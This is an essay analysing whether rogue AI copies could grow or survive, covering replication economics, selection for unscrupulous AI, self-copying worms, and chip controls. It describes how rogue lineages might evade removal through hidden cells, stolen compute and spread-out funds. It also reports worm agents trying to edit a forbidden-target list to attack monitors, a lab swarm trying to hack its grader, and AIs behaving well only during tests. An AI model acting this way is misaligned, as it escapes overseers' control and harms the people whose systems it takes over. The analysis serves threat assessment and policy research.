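The theorem concerns shares of long-run influence, so it does not support the premise that resources translate into defence. Christiano ends his post with a claim that would support it, which is that a large majority does not have to copy a harmful minority's strategy because it can stop the minority. This is often true of human minorities, but to stop a rogue AI the majority would have to find the copies of the AI and act before they do the damage. Symmetry does not determine whether the majority could do either.

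## The case that a small start does not keep rogue AI small

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that a rogue AI cannot grow faster than everyone else. Most people who worry about rogue AI think it could, at least for a while, or that it could do great damage without ever holding a large share of resources.

### A copy that pays for the next one

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, wrote the post that Ngo answered in 2024. Segerie's argument starts from the price of renting a data-centre chip, say $1 an hour. If a copy can consistently earn more than that without human help, it can save the surplus and rent a chip for another copy, which then does the same. Ten copies earning $1.10 an hour each can pay for an eleventh, but at 90 cents each they slowly run out of money. A small improvement in earning power could therefore let copies multiply where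 they would otherwise have died out, which is partly why Segerie thought the change might be very sudden.

A larger model would have to earn more to pay for the chips it runs on. At Segerie's price of $1 per chip-hour, a trillion-parameter copy on 25 chips would have to earn $25 an hour, although it could presumably do better-paid work than a small model.

Segerie thought the number of copies would probably level off, but that removing them all would be far too difficult and disruptive. The original weights would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody can delete them. Restarting every machine at Amazon and the other cloud companies would not be enough, because copies could lie dormant on private computers or people could download the model and start it again. Shutting down the internet would disrupt food deliveries to cities. Any copy that survived could spread again.

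So far this is compatible with Ngo's view that rogue AI would live at the fringes. Segerie expected worse because the surviving copies would evolve. Copies that hide well and resist shutdown leave more descendants than others, so the population should become harder to remove over time. He mentioned a simulation of evolution in which organisms escaped elimination by playing dead. He also thought selection would act on goals, so that a lineage that began with the goal of making money could end up mostly as variants that put their own survival first.

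Segerie estimated a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if rogue AI could adapt fully, which for him included hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. He expected early versions to be fairly stupid and thought people could probably stop them if the AIs caused enough disruption. He was more afraid of the next generation, and thought humanity would lose control long before anyone died as a result. His guess for when this might begin ranged from six months to five years.

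Segerie's 60% is a personal judgement, and it applies only to an AI that can already hide and resist shutdown. Such an AI would have beaten most of the defences that Ngo was counting on, so someone could accept the figure and still think the overall danger small. Segerie's argument also depends on the surviving copies continuing to change in useful ways, which copying alone does not guarantee.

### Selection for fewer scruples

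Segerie relied here on an argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions do not mention genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. He expects companies to adapt their systems to different jobs, and developers to reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch. He also expects customers to drop systems that perform badly and competitors to imitate the ones that perform well.

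Hendrycks then argues that this process favours *selfish* systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first has and some more. Hendrycks expects systems like the second to do better on average, and competition to push other companies towards them. He doubts that the usual sources of cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans, and very capable AIs might gain little from human help.

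The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how a trait spreads. Let z be 1 for an AI without scruples and 0 for an AI with them, and let w be the number of successors each AI leaves in the next generation. A bar marks an average over the population, and E means the same thing. The share of AIs without scruples then changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if AIs without scruples leave more successors. The second term covers differences between an AI and its successors.

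As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 AIs have no scruples and leave 1.2 successors each, while the other 90 leave one each. The next generation has 102 members, of which 12 have no scruples, so their share rises from 10 per cent to about 11.8. If successors always resemble their predecessors, the share passes half in the thirteenth generation. But if developers retrain 15 per cent of the AIs without scruples in that next generation, only 10.2 of the 12 remain and the share is back at 10 per cent. Strong selection can therefore leave the share unchanged, as long as somebody keeps retraining enough of these AIs.

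Hendrycks's own remedies are mostly attempts at this kind of correction. He proposes better training objectives, an artificial conscience (a separate module that blocks immoral actions), automatic inspection of a model's inner workings, and institutions such as regulation and alliances of cooperative AIs against defectors. He thinks all of these are imperfect, but hopes that several together will catch what each one misses. For example, an AI could behave well only during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only during emissions tests. *AI and Evolution*, a short summary of the paper, expresses optimism that careful people can keep AI beneficial.

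Ngo called the argument "fairly weak" in his reply to Segerie, but gave no reasons there and referred readers to his posts on Twitter. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from a verbal argument when biology and economics are full of models he could have used. The Price equation does not resolve this complaint, because it describes how any trait spreads and cannot show whether unscrupulous AIs will leave more successors.

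In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions can hold for AI but do not find the argument compelling as it stands. Processes can be more or less Darwinian, and AI development can meet the minimum conditions without being much like evolution in the wild. Dog breeding also involves variation, inheritance and unequal success, and it has produced animals much tamer than wolves.

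This objection seems strong for AI systems that people build, sell and replace, which are the ones Hendrycks mostly has in mind. Developers can choose obedient systems, provided that they can recognise obedience and competition does not push them to accept less of it. But no developer chooses among rogue copies or retrains those that behave badly. The copies survive or disappear according to whether they find compute and avoid removal. Hendrycks's argument may therefore be weaker for the AI he wrote about than for the rogue copies that worried Segerie.

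Selection still needs variation, and a lineage that only copies files has very little, because copies of the same weights are identical. The differences would have to come from changes to the model, its instructions or its tools.

### Worms that mutate

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer worm that runs on small open-weight models. Older worms depend on weaknesses that their makers chose beforehand. WannaCry used a single weakness to disrupt critical infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, according to the researchers' overview at CleverHans. Fixing that weakness is enough to stop such a worm. The new worm works out a separate attack for each machine, so no single fix stops it.

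A forum user called Derelict, who had experience with evolutionary algorithms, read the paper after the Hugging Face attack and explained it in *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (2026). The worm's only goal was to copy itself. Over seven days, it infected an average of just over 60 per cent of a test network of mixed operating systems. Some of its agents also tried to edit a file listing machines they were forbidden to attack, so that they could attack monitoring machines. The experiment's safeguards prevented this, but Derelict thought agents might succeed in a less secure network.

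The 60 per cent figure is weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread on the internet. As a commenter pointed out, the researchers had planted a weakness in practically every machine in the test, and there were no active defenders. The test does show that small models can carry out the whole cycle of finding a machine, breaking in and installing themselves.

Derelict describes a worm that does not exist yet as more worrying. In the experiment, the agents' tools and routines stayed the same from copy to copy. If each agent tried to improve them when it copied itself, the worm would have variation as well as inheritance and unequal success, and the population could adapt to the defenses against it. Agents could also work at night and use only part of a machine's capacity. This would slow their spread and give the owner more time to notice them, but it would also make them harder to notice.

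None of this requires the worm to train a new model. One commenter thought that a swarm could try out many sets of instructions and tools at once while its weights stayed the same, much as human culture has advanced without much change in the brain. The commenter also suggested that an agent that could not copy its own weights might write its goals into the instructions of an open-weight model and let that model spread them. If this worked reliably, a rogue lineage could keep its goals while moving to better models as other people released them. But the new model would have to follow the old one's instructions, and the suggestion is speculation.

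Another commenter estimated a 20 per cent chance that such worms would appear by the end of 2026 and an 80 per cent chance that people would see them in the wild by the end of 2027. The commenter expected them to hit the worst-protected networks first and cause roughly as much trouble as conventional attacks, such as ransomware in public offices. So some people who expect these worms do not think they will threaten humanity's survival.

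### A specialist with free chips

In the later forum discussion about defenders with frontier models, Derelict objected that attackers use stolen compute while defenders pay for theirs. The worm could also look for models stronger than its own small one already running on the machines it enters, or steal the access keys that customers use to reach frontier models over the internet.

A worm has to find chips to steal, and it loses them when the owner notices. Defenders also have an advantage of scale, because a company that finds and fixes a weakness can send the fix to millions of customers at little extra cost. So the worm's ability to steal computing power that defenders must pay for does not by itself decide who wins. That ability matters most on machines whose owners never install the fix, because the worm can keep using them without paying.

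Derelict's other objection was that a worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding removal. If this is right, a lineage could be years behind frontier models in most respects and still spread.

The defenders' advocate replied that how good a worm is at these things depends on how well its targets are protected, and expected frontier models to improve that protection until weak models could not get past it. Derelict asked how much of this defensive work was happening, and thought the Hugging Face attack was evidence against it, since companies were running frontier agents with too little oversight.

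Even if an evolving swarm spread widely, it might also be unable to plan a takeover. One participant in the discussion expected its members to follow local incentives and to be nearly incapable of scheming together over the long term. Selection favors whatever helps a copy spread now, and a patient plan to take over the world may not help it do that.

### A swarm that starts inside a laboratory

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated. The incident was one of two reasons Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a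 more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

Amodei presents this as something he worries could happen. The opening paragraph of Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gives the timing as "within half a year", which is only the early end of his range. He knows a great deal about unreleased models, which is a reason to give his view weight, but he may not be impartial, because he runs a company that would have a say in how the industry slowed down.

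His swarm starts with more computing power than Segerie's lineage or Derelict's worm. The Hugging Face agents belonged to one of the largest AI developers and ran on its frontier models, so they did not have to build up from a few stolen machines. Derelict understood that each agent had a fixed budget of tokens and stopped working when it ran out. A persistent swarm would have to find its own computing power after the developer cut it off, and most computers in a botnet can run only small models. It would then be in much the same position as the worm, unless it still controlled a data centre or could keep using somebody else's frontier model.

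Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would be an enormous disaster, though it would equal less than 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. A swarm could cause it without holding a large share of the world's resources for long. Amodei's warning therefore bears more on how much harm a rogue AI could do than on whether it would grow to rival the incumbents.

### The claims underneath

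The case that a small start does not keep rogue AI small rests on three claims, though not every supporter relies on all three.

One argument that a rogue AI could outgrow a small start is that it has no alignment tax. It does not have to pass safety tests, wait for a person's approval or turn down a profitable crime. Hendrycks makes the most general form of this argument, that an AI with fewer rules has more options. But a rogue AI also has to hide, and if it must keep moving between machines, it loses time that a legitimate AI can spend working.

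The second claim is that a rogue AI can use stolen resources. Derelict relies heavily on this claim, while Segerie's first calculation assumes the copies pay rent. Theft matters because the incumbents own nearly all the chips, but their ownership limits a rogue AI only if they can also control who uses the chips.

The third claim is about exponential growth, in which each copy helps produce more copies. If nothing slowed it down, a lineage on 100 chips would need a little over 13 doublings to reach a million. Growth also makes the other two claims more important. If the tax on its opponents or the stolen chips let a rogue lineage grow faster than its opponents month after month, its share keeps rising until it runs out of chips to take or defenders remove copies faster than it can make them.

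## The case that rogue AI survives as a lasting minority

A rogue lineage could stay small and still be impossible to get rid of. Several people took roughly this position in the 2024 exchange between Ngo and Segerie. They accepted that rogue AI would struggle to compete with the leading laboratories, but doubted that anyone could remove the last copies.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, thought that dozens or hundreds of separate rogue AI cells might survive. He gave his reasons in a comment on Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024).

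Wijk assumed that the rogue AI already had money and asked what else could stop it. It would still have to get chips, keep them running and avoid the police. Untracked chips are all over the world, including gaming cards in ordinary shops. Even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated those cards, a few countries with laxer rules would be enough to supply the AI. It could keep its chips with hosting companies that ask few questions, or in ordinary offices, because each installation needs little power. As for the police, Wijk noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived very expensive campaigns against them.

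He did not claim that rogue AI could reach a 5% share of the world's graphics processors, and he expected its position to worsen as the world handled new chips more carefully. He also did not claim that the skills needed to survive would be enough for a takeover, or even for significant damage.

METR later reached a similar conclusion, though this is not very independent support for Wijk, since he worked there. According to PulseAugur's automated summary of METR's work, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue AI. Yet METR gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and preferred to measure general autonomy.

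Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, added that a rogue lineage might have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has had. Ngo replied that more labour would also make the lineage easier to detect. Greenblatt doubted Ngo's claim that it would be relatively easy to stop a rogue AI from paying for compute. He argued that this would mean controlling who rents ordinary servers with eight data-centre chips. Another participant had rented three of them the week before without any identity check.

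Ngo's point about labour seems right, but it mostly limits how large a lineage can get. Detection could keep the rogue population down without eliminating it.

### Surviving takes far less than competing

The table reuses the earlier hypothetical world of 20 million AI chips and the illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour. It compares a hundred separate rogue cells of various sizes with the 5% share that Wijk declined to predict.

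| What the rogue AI runs | Chips | Share of all chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells with 1 chip each | 100 | 0.0005% | $1.8 million |
| 100 cells with 25 chips each | 2,500 | 0.0125% | $44 million |
| 100 cells with 160 chips each | 16,000 | 0.08% | $280 million |
| 5% of the world's chips | 1,000,000 | 5% | $17.5 billion |

The cells of 160 chips come from a rough calculation by Wijk. He imagined running a very large model of 10,000 gigabytes on 20 rented servers with eight chips each, and asked whether an ordinary data-centre connection between them would be fast enough. Each token requires one server to pass about 32 kilobytes to the next, so a connection of one gigabyte per second carries at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the chips would run at about 20–25% of their capacity. Each answer would arrive slowly, but the cell could work on many at once.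 Wijk thought this would probably work, though he called the calculation hasty. If he is right, a rogue AI could run a frontier-sized model without renting a specially connected cluster.

Even the hundred largest cells would use less than a thousandth of the world's chips. The incumbents could have a thousand times as much compute and the cells would still have enough to keep running. So someone can accept the resource argument's full account of the gap and still reject the idea that rogue AI would run out of compute.

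The rent is a bigger problem than the number of chips. A year's rent for one 160-chip cell would be $2.8 million, and Ngo expected rogue AI that spent millions on compute to attract police attention. For a one-chip cell it would be about $17,500, less than many people's salaries. So the case for survival is much stronger for small models than for frontier models, unless those can run on chips that somebody else pays for.

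Splitting into cells also helps only if the cells fail separately. If defenders find each of n cells with probability q, and finding one does not help them find another, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − qⁿ

If there are 100 cells and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one survives. Defenders would need a 99.9% chance of finding each cell to bring this down to about 10%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and if one mistake exposed them all, a hundred cells would be hardly safer than one. Wijk said that each cell would need enough labour to work out its own security. This may be hard, because the cells might all come up with the same plan, unlike members of an insurgency, who have different habits.

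### Where a small population could live

Rogue AI could run on neglected computers, although most of them can run only small models. It could also rent servers, as criminals already do, from hosting companies that ignore complaints and accept cryptocurrency. A company that does not check who its customers are would probably not notice that one of them was an AI.

A rogue agent that borrows a running model, as the attack agent in Symantec's decoy tried to do, needs only a cheap server to run its own software, and some companies offer servers for free. It could also pay for the model with its former user's credit card.

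*Personality self-replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, describes how such agents could spread. It concerns agents like those built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and lets it work for long periods. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from others by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe its character and aims. Its notes and history may add more. In the post's example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the new agent. The copy is not yet rogue, because Alice asked for it. It would become rogue if she lost control of it and it carried on without her permission.

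An agent can copy its files much faster than it can copy the model it runs on. A megabyte of text, enough for plenty of notes, takes about a second to upload on a slow home connection. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters fill about a terabyte and would take more than nine days on the same connection. But an agent that copies only its files still depends on whoever runs the model, unlike a lineage with its own weights and chips.

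The post credits the idea to RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tests mostly measure the skills a model would need to copy its own weights.

*Personality self-replicators* considers several ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can delete an agent's server, but they have to notice the agent first, and it looks like any other web application that uses a language model. Model providers can refuse to serve an agent, but it can switch to another provider. Banks can block its cards, but cryptocurrency is harder to block. Defenders can also exploit security holes in the agents' software until its makers fix them. The post expects shutdown to be simple in the easiest cases and very difficult if the agent uses an open-weight model and runs on a network with no central operator. A project called Moltbunker claimed to offer such a network. The post describes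 it as probably a cryptocurrency scam, but considers it plausible that a working version would appear within a year.

In the discussion, the author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams started by people. This was mainly because only a few companies had models good enough to run these agents for long, so those companies could stop most of them. That protection weakens as open-weight models improve. The author expects rogue agents to run on open-weight models or take their own weights with them when they can, because this would make them harder to shut down.

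The post also mentions Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year the malware was spreading again. This shows that a criminal operation can recover from a large international campaign. Emotet's recovery is weaker evidence about rogue AI, because people could rebuild Emotet, while a rogue lineage would need a surviving copy or a human willing to restart it. Such people may exist, since the post describes a project called Automaton whose creator likes the idea of releasing self-copying agents into the wild.

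One commenter expected these agents to make many copies and give little money to each. An agent with enough cryptocurrency for 500 million tokens could give it all to one successor or split it among a hundred, leaving each with enough for 5 million tokens. Splitting it is safer because current agents are bad at holding on to money. If someone tricks one copy out of its funds, the other 99 can continue unless the same trick works on them too.

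### What a lasting minority could change

Segerie and Ngo disagreed about how much a permanent rogue population would matter. Segerie thought the world might be stuck forever with something like ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent whose user told it to destroy humanity. He called this "pretty annoying" rather than existential, but expected people to die. Ngo replied that such harm would be incredibly small compared with the benefits of AI, and that a problem that might get worse after an unknown number of years did not justify the phrase "point of no return". Segerie conceded that some of his wording had gone too far, but still thought "no return" fairly described agents that nobody could remove.

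Another commenter on Segerie's post thought rogue AI could devastate the internet without taking control of the physical world. Banks might fail, and people might be unable to trust any connected device. They might value computers that had been offline since before the event, as scientists value steel made before the first nuclear tests. This would be far worse than the scams and spam that *Personality self-replicators* mostly expects, and it would probably require much better hackers than the agents it describes.

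A lasting population could also become harder to remove, as Segerie expected. The commenter who expected many cheap copies warned against measures that kill most of them and then stop, because the survivors would be those the measures do not affect, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The commenter also saw some benefit in meeting clumsy agents early, because they would use up the easiest money from scams before more capable agents arrived and give defenders some practice.

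People might also decide to leave rogue AI alone. One participant in the 2024 exchange was only about 60% confident that humanity would try to hunt down every autonomous AI. They knew of no law against an otherwise law-abiding AI running by itself, and a global search would need the help of dozens of countries. An agent that caused no visible trouble might look much like a small company. Wijk had argued that rogue AI might survive a determined effort to remove it, and it would survive much more easily without one.

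Greenblatt was most worried that rogue AI would catch up if the world tried to slow AI development. He thought cutting off rogue AI completely could be much harder than slowing the laboratories, and might require measures that most organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents that commit crimes to reach vulnerable resources before rogue AI does.

If a serious slowdown attempt would otherwise have had a 50% chance of working, his estimate of a 20% reduction would lower that to 40%, or to 30% if he meant percentage points. He thought there was about a 60% chance that Ngo was right that a world able to pause AI development could also throttle rogue AI, but that was not high enough to reassure him.

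*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives some support to Ngo. According to the paper, a halt would work mainly by limiting access to large quantities of AI chips, monitoring what they run or switching them off, and the same methods would help restrict particular dangerous activities. Such controls would probably stop a rogue lineage from training a frontier model, but they would be much less effective against a hundred small cells, which could keep improving their software and tools. This might matter little during a six-month pause but a great deal during a ten-year one. A laboratory unwilling to stop could also cite the surviving cells as a reason to keep its own models ahead, even if the cells were nowhere near catching up.

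## What states and firms command, and whether they can keep rogue AI out

A hundred rogue cells might survive on less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips. Whether they could get that many depends partly on how many chips states and firms own, but mostly on how well those owners control who uses them.

### What the incumbents own

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the hypothetical world in the earlier calculations was about the right size. Some chips are much faster than others, so capacity is easier to compare in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the number of operations per second that Nvidia's H100 chip is rated to perform. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, one of Google's newer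 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The table gives Epoch's estimates for the incumbents' side.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Capacity sold by the end of 2025 | about 20 million H100-equivalents |
| Capacity running at the end of 2025 | about 12–16 million H100-equivalents |
| Growth | capacity sold per quarter doubles about every 9 months |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% |
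| Owned by Chinese companies | just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips |
| Owned by everyone else | about 24% |
| Power capacity of all AI data centres, late 2025 | tens of gigawatts (New York State's peak demand is about 31) |
| One very large site (New Carlisle, Indiana) | about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts, $35 billion |
| AI capital spending in 2026 | approaching $1 trillion a year |

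These figures come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and the true sales of a given chip could easily be higher or lower by a factor of 1.5. The number of chips running is even less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at 16 million if new chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two.

The stock of AI chips has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the capacity sold up to the end of 2025. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

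The gap in money is also very large. AI capital spending in 2026 is about 3,500 times the $280 million a year that the hundred largest cells in the earlier comparison would pay in rent. The incumbents may not be able to keep spending at this rate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five largest owners are on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so they would increasingly depend on savings or loans.

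Governments own fairly little of the hardware, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the share owned by governments and universities has shrunk over time. States mostly contribute laws, police and control over borders.

Epoch AI estimates that 29% of the world's AI compute, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, lies outside the five largest owners. Chinese companies own about a million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest belong to smaller cloud companies, AI developers such as xAI and many other buyers. A lineage that got hold of one in 29 of the chips outside the five would have 1% of the world's compute. The outside share has fallen from 37% in early 2024, which should make it easier to keep rogue AI out. But the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 alone, and the amount outside the five has more than doubled.

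The ownership figures also make exclusion look easier than it is, because four of the five largest owners rent chips to others, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. About half of Google's AI computing, for instance, goes to its cloud division. The five leading AI developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, probably less than half of the total in operation, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of the rest serves thousands of other customers, and a rogue AI could try to become one of them. Exclusion therefore has to work at the big cloud companies as well as in the other 29%.

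### How the barriers leak

A cloud company can ask new customers for a payment card, an identity document or company papers before it rents them powerful chips. These checks establish whose name is on the account, but a rogue AI might be using a real person's account, as Alice's agent used hers. It could also look for a company that doesn't make these checks.

Most of the evidence on how common such companies are is anecdotal. The participant in the 2024 exchange who rented three servers without an identity check got 24 data-centre chips, one fewer than the 25 needed for a trillion-parameter model. Chips have since become harder to get, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. A seller with a queue of customers can turn away suspicious ones without losing business, but it may instead rent to whoever pays most.

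Banks and company registries check identities too. A rogue AI cannot open a bank account or found a company in its own name, so it would need a forged identity or a person to act for it. The chip trade suggests that a front company can make large purchases despite these checks. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on towards China. If the allegations are true, that company was able to register, order the equipment and pay for it, even though, according to the indictment, it could not have stored or used so many servers. But it allegedly had help from insiders at the manufacturer, which a rogue AI might find hard to arrange.

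Export controls restrict where chips may go. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese customers may generally rent chips in other countries, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on use. The controls would not stop a rogue AI from renting a server in Virginia, because that involves no export. They would matter mainly if the AI tried to buy its own hardware in a restricted country.

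Smuggling is the best evidence of how much gets past such controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's compute.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, then scaled the result up to account for smuggling that bypassed those sellers, which gave about 700,000. The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Epoch's central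 guess is that about a quarter has been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Chip smugglers had advantages that a rogue AI would lack. They had many customers in China, where selling the chips is legal, and American investigators could not easily recover chips that had crossed the border. Investigators often learn of a shipment long after it has arrived, when they catch a repeat offender and uncover earlier deals. A rogue AI would be more vulnerable if its chips were in a country whose police would switch them off.

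But a rogue AI lineage needs far fewer chips than China does. One per cent of the smuggled amount would be 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to run 264 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Supplying that many would not require a $2.5 billion order, and Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes one as small as a college student with six chips.

The last barrier is physical, since whoever controls a building can cut its power, whatever software is running inside. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. But one of Wijk's 160-chip cells would draw only about 160 kilowatts, roughly what a supermarket uses.

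The incumbents' firmest physical control is over new chips. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A lineage that could not buy new chips would have to run on old ones. If the world's stock kept tripling each year, a fixed holding would fall to a ninth of its original share within two years. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, so the lineage would probably fall behind faster than that. It could still keep running until its chips wore out or somebody found them.

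### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control who has advanced AI chips much more tightly, treating the chips much as they treat enriched uranium. The proposal is mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but many of the same measures would also affect a rogue lineage.

Under the plan, a company selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record could get an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. Inspectors would also check that chips declared broken or obsolete had gone out of use, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

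The chips could do some of the checking themselves. A chip can estimate its location by timing signals to several known landmarks, since a quick reply means the landmark must be fairly close. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. A chip in the wrong country could then switch itself off. Chips could also be made to require a new cryptographic permission at regular intervals, and to connect only to chips on an approved list.

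Hendrycks and colleagues think an update to the chips' built-in software could provide much of this, because chips such as the H100 already have related security features. They expect the update to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to make security perfect.

These measures would be most useful against a rogue AI that bought or smuggled its own hardware. If it rented a server under a false name, the chip would be licensed, untampered with and in its declared building, so it would pass most of the checks. The plan's identity checks are for customers who want access to dangerous AI abilities, such as help with virology. A lineage running its own weights would not need to ask anyone for that access.

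The regular permissions would help more. Once investigators had traced a rogue copy to particular chips, they could refuse the next permission and the chips would stop working, even in a country whose police would not help. But whoever controlled the permissions could switch off other people's computers. China might be reluctant to run part of its economy on chips that Washington could disable, and criminals or a rogue AI might try to steal the keys.

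American policy has since moved partly in the opposite direction. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world. In April 2025 it had restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, but it lifted the restriction in July. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200.

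Prosecutors have pursued smugglers more actively, and Epoch AI thinks that disrupting several large operations may have reduced the flow. Even so, the top of the 90% interval for the smuggled total is more than five times the bottom. The inventory that Hendrycks and colleagues want would give governments a much better idea of how many chips were missing.

### Whether the coalition would act together

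All these barriers depend on governments and companies that may not want the same thing, and a state can undermine a common effort. Many ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' files and demand payment, have worked from Russia for years, and the authorities there have mostly left them alone as long as they attacked foreigners. Russia's security service did arrest members of the REvil gang in January 2022 at the request of the United States, but the cooperation broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

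Governments would probably be less willing to harbour a rogue AI than a gang. A government can threaten a gang's members or ask them for favours, because they live in the country and have families there. It would have much less leverage over a rogue AI, which might attack the government's own computers next. Some governments might still tolerate a rogue AI that mostly harmed their enemies, or fail to notice it. Poor countries might also have few investigators to spare for a company that paid its bills and caused no local trouble.

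Firms have a milder version of the same problem. A cloud company earns money from a rogue AI that pays for its computing, and if something goes wrong, most of the damage falls on other people. Large cloud companies have reputations and government contracts to protect, but a small one may have neither, and strict checks could send its customers to a competitor.

Sellers sometimes look closely at large orders, but they may not be checking for smuggling. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, a broker arranged a $120 million order so big that Nvidia had to send staff to the site to make sure the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

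The rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that both countries would guard their chips out of self-interest, and point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. But few people in the Russian government wanted uranium to go missing, whereas China may get a third of its compute from smuggled chips, which would give it a reason to avoid an honest inventory.

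The same authors also expect rival states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and want states to prepare cyberattacks on data centres to do so. They think the threat would deter reckless projects. But it could also make rogue AI harder to deal with, because a government whose data centre was attacked might not know whether a rogue AI or a foreign power was responsible. If it suspected the foreign power, it would be unlikely to ask that power for help or share details of the weakness the attacker had used.

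A direct line between the two governments could make this kind of mistake less likely. The United States announced an AI-incident channel and a regular dialogue with China on 25 September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This seems useful in an emergency, but it is a much smaller commitment than searching domestic data centres for rogue copies or checking everyone who rents a chip.

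Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so three of the five largest owners of AI chips (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) are missing. Better internal controls could prevent some AI systems from escaping, but they would not stop an escaped system from renting chips elsewhere.

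### How many suppliers would have to cooperate

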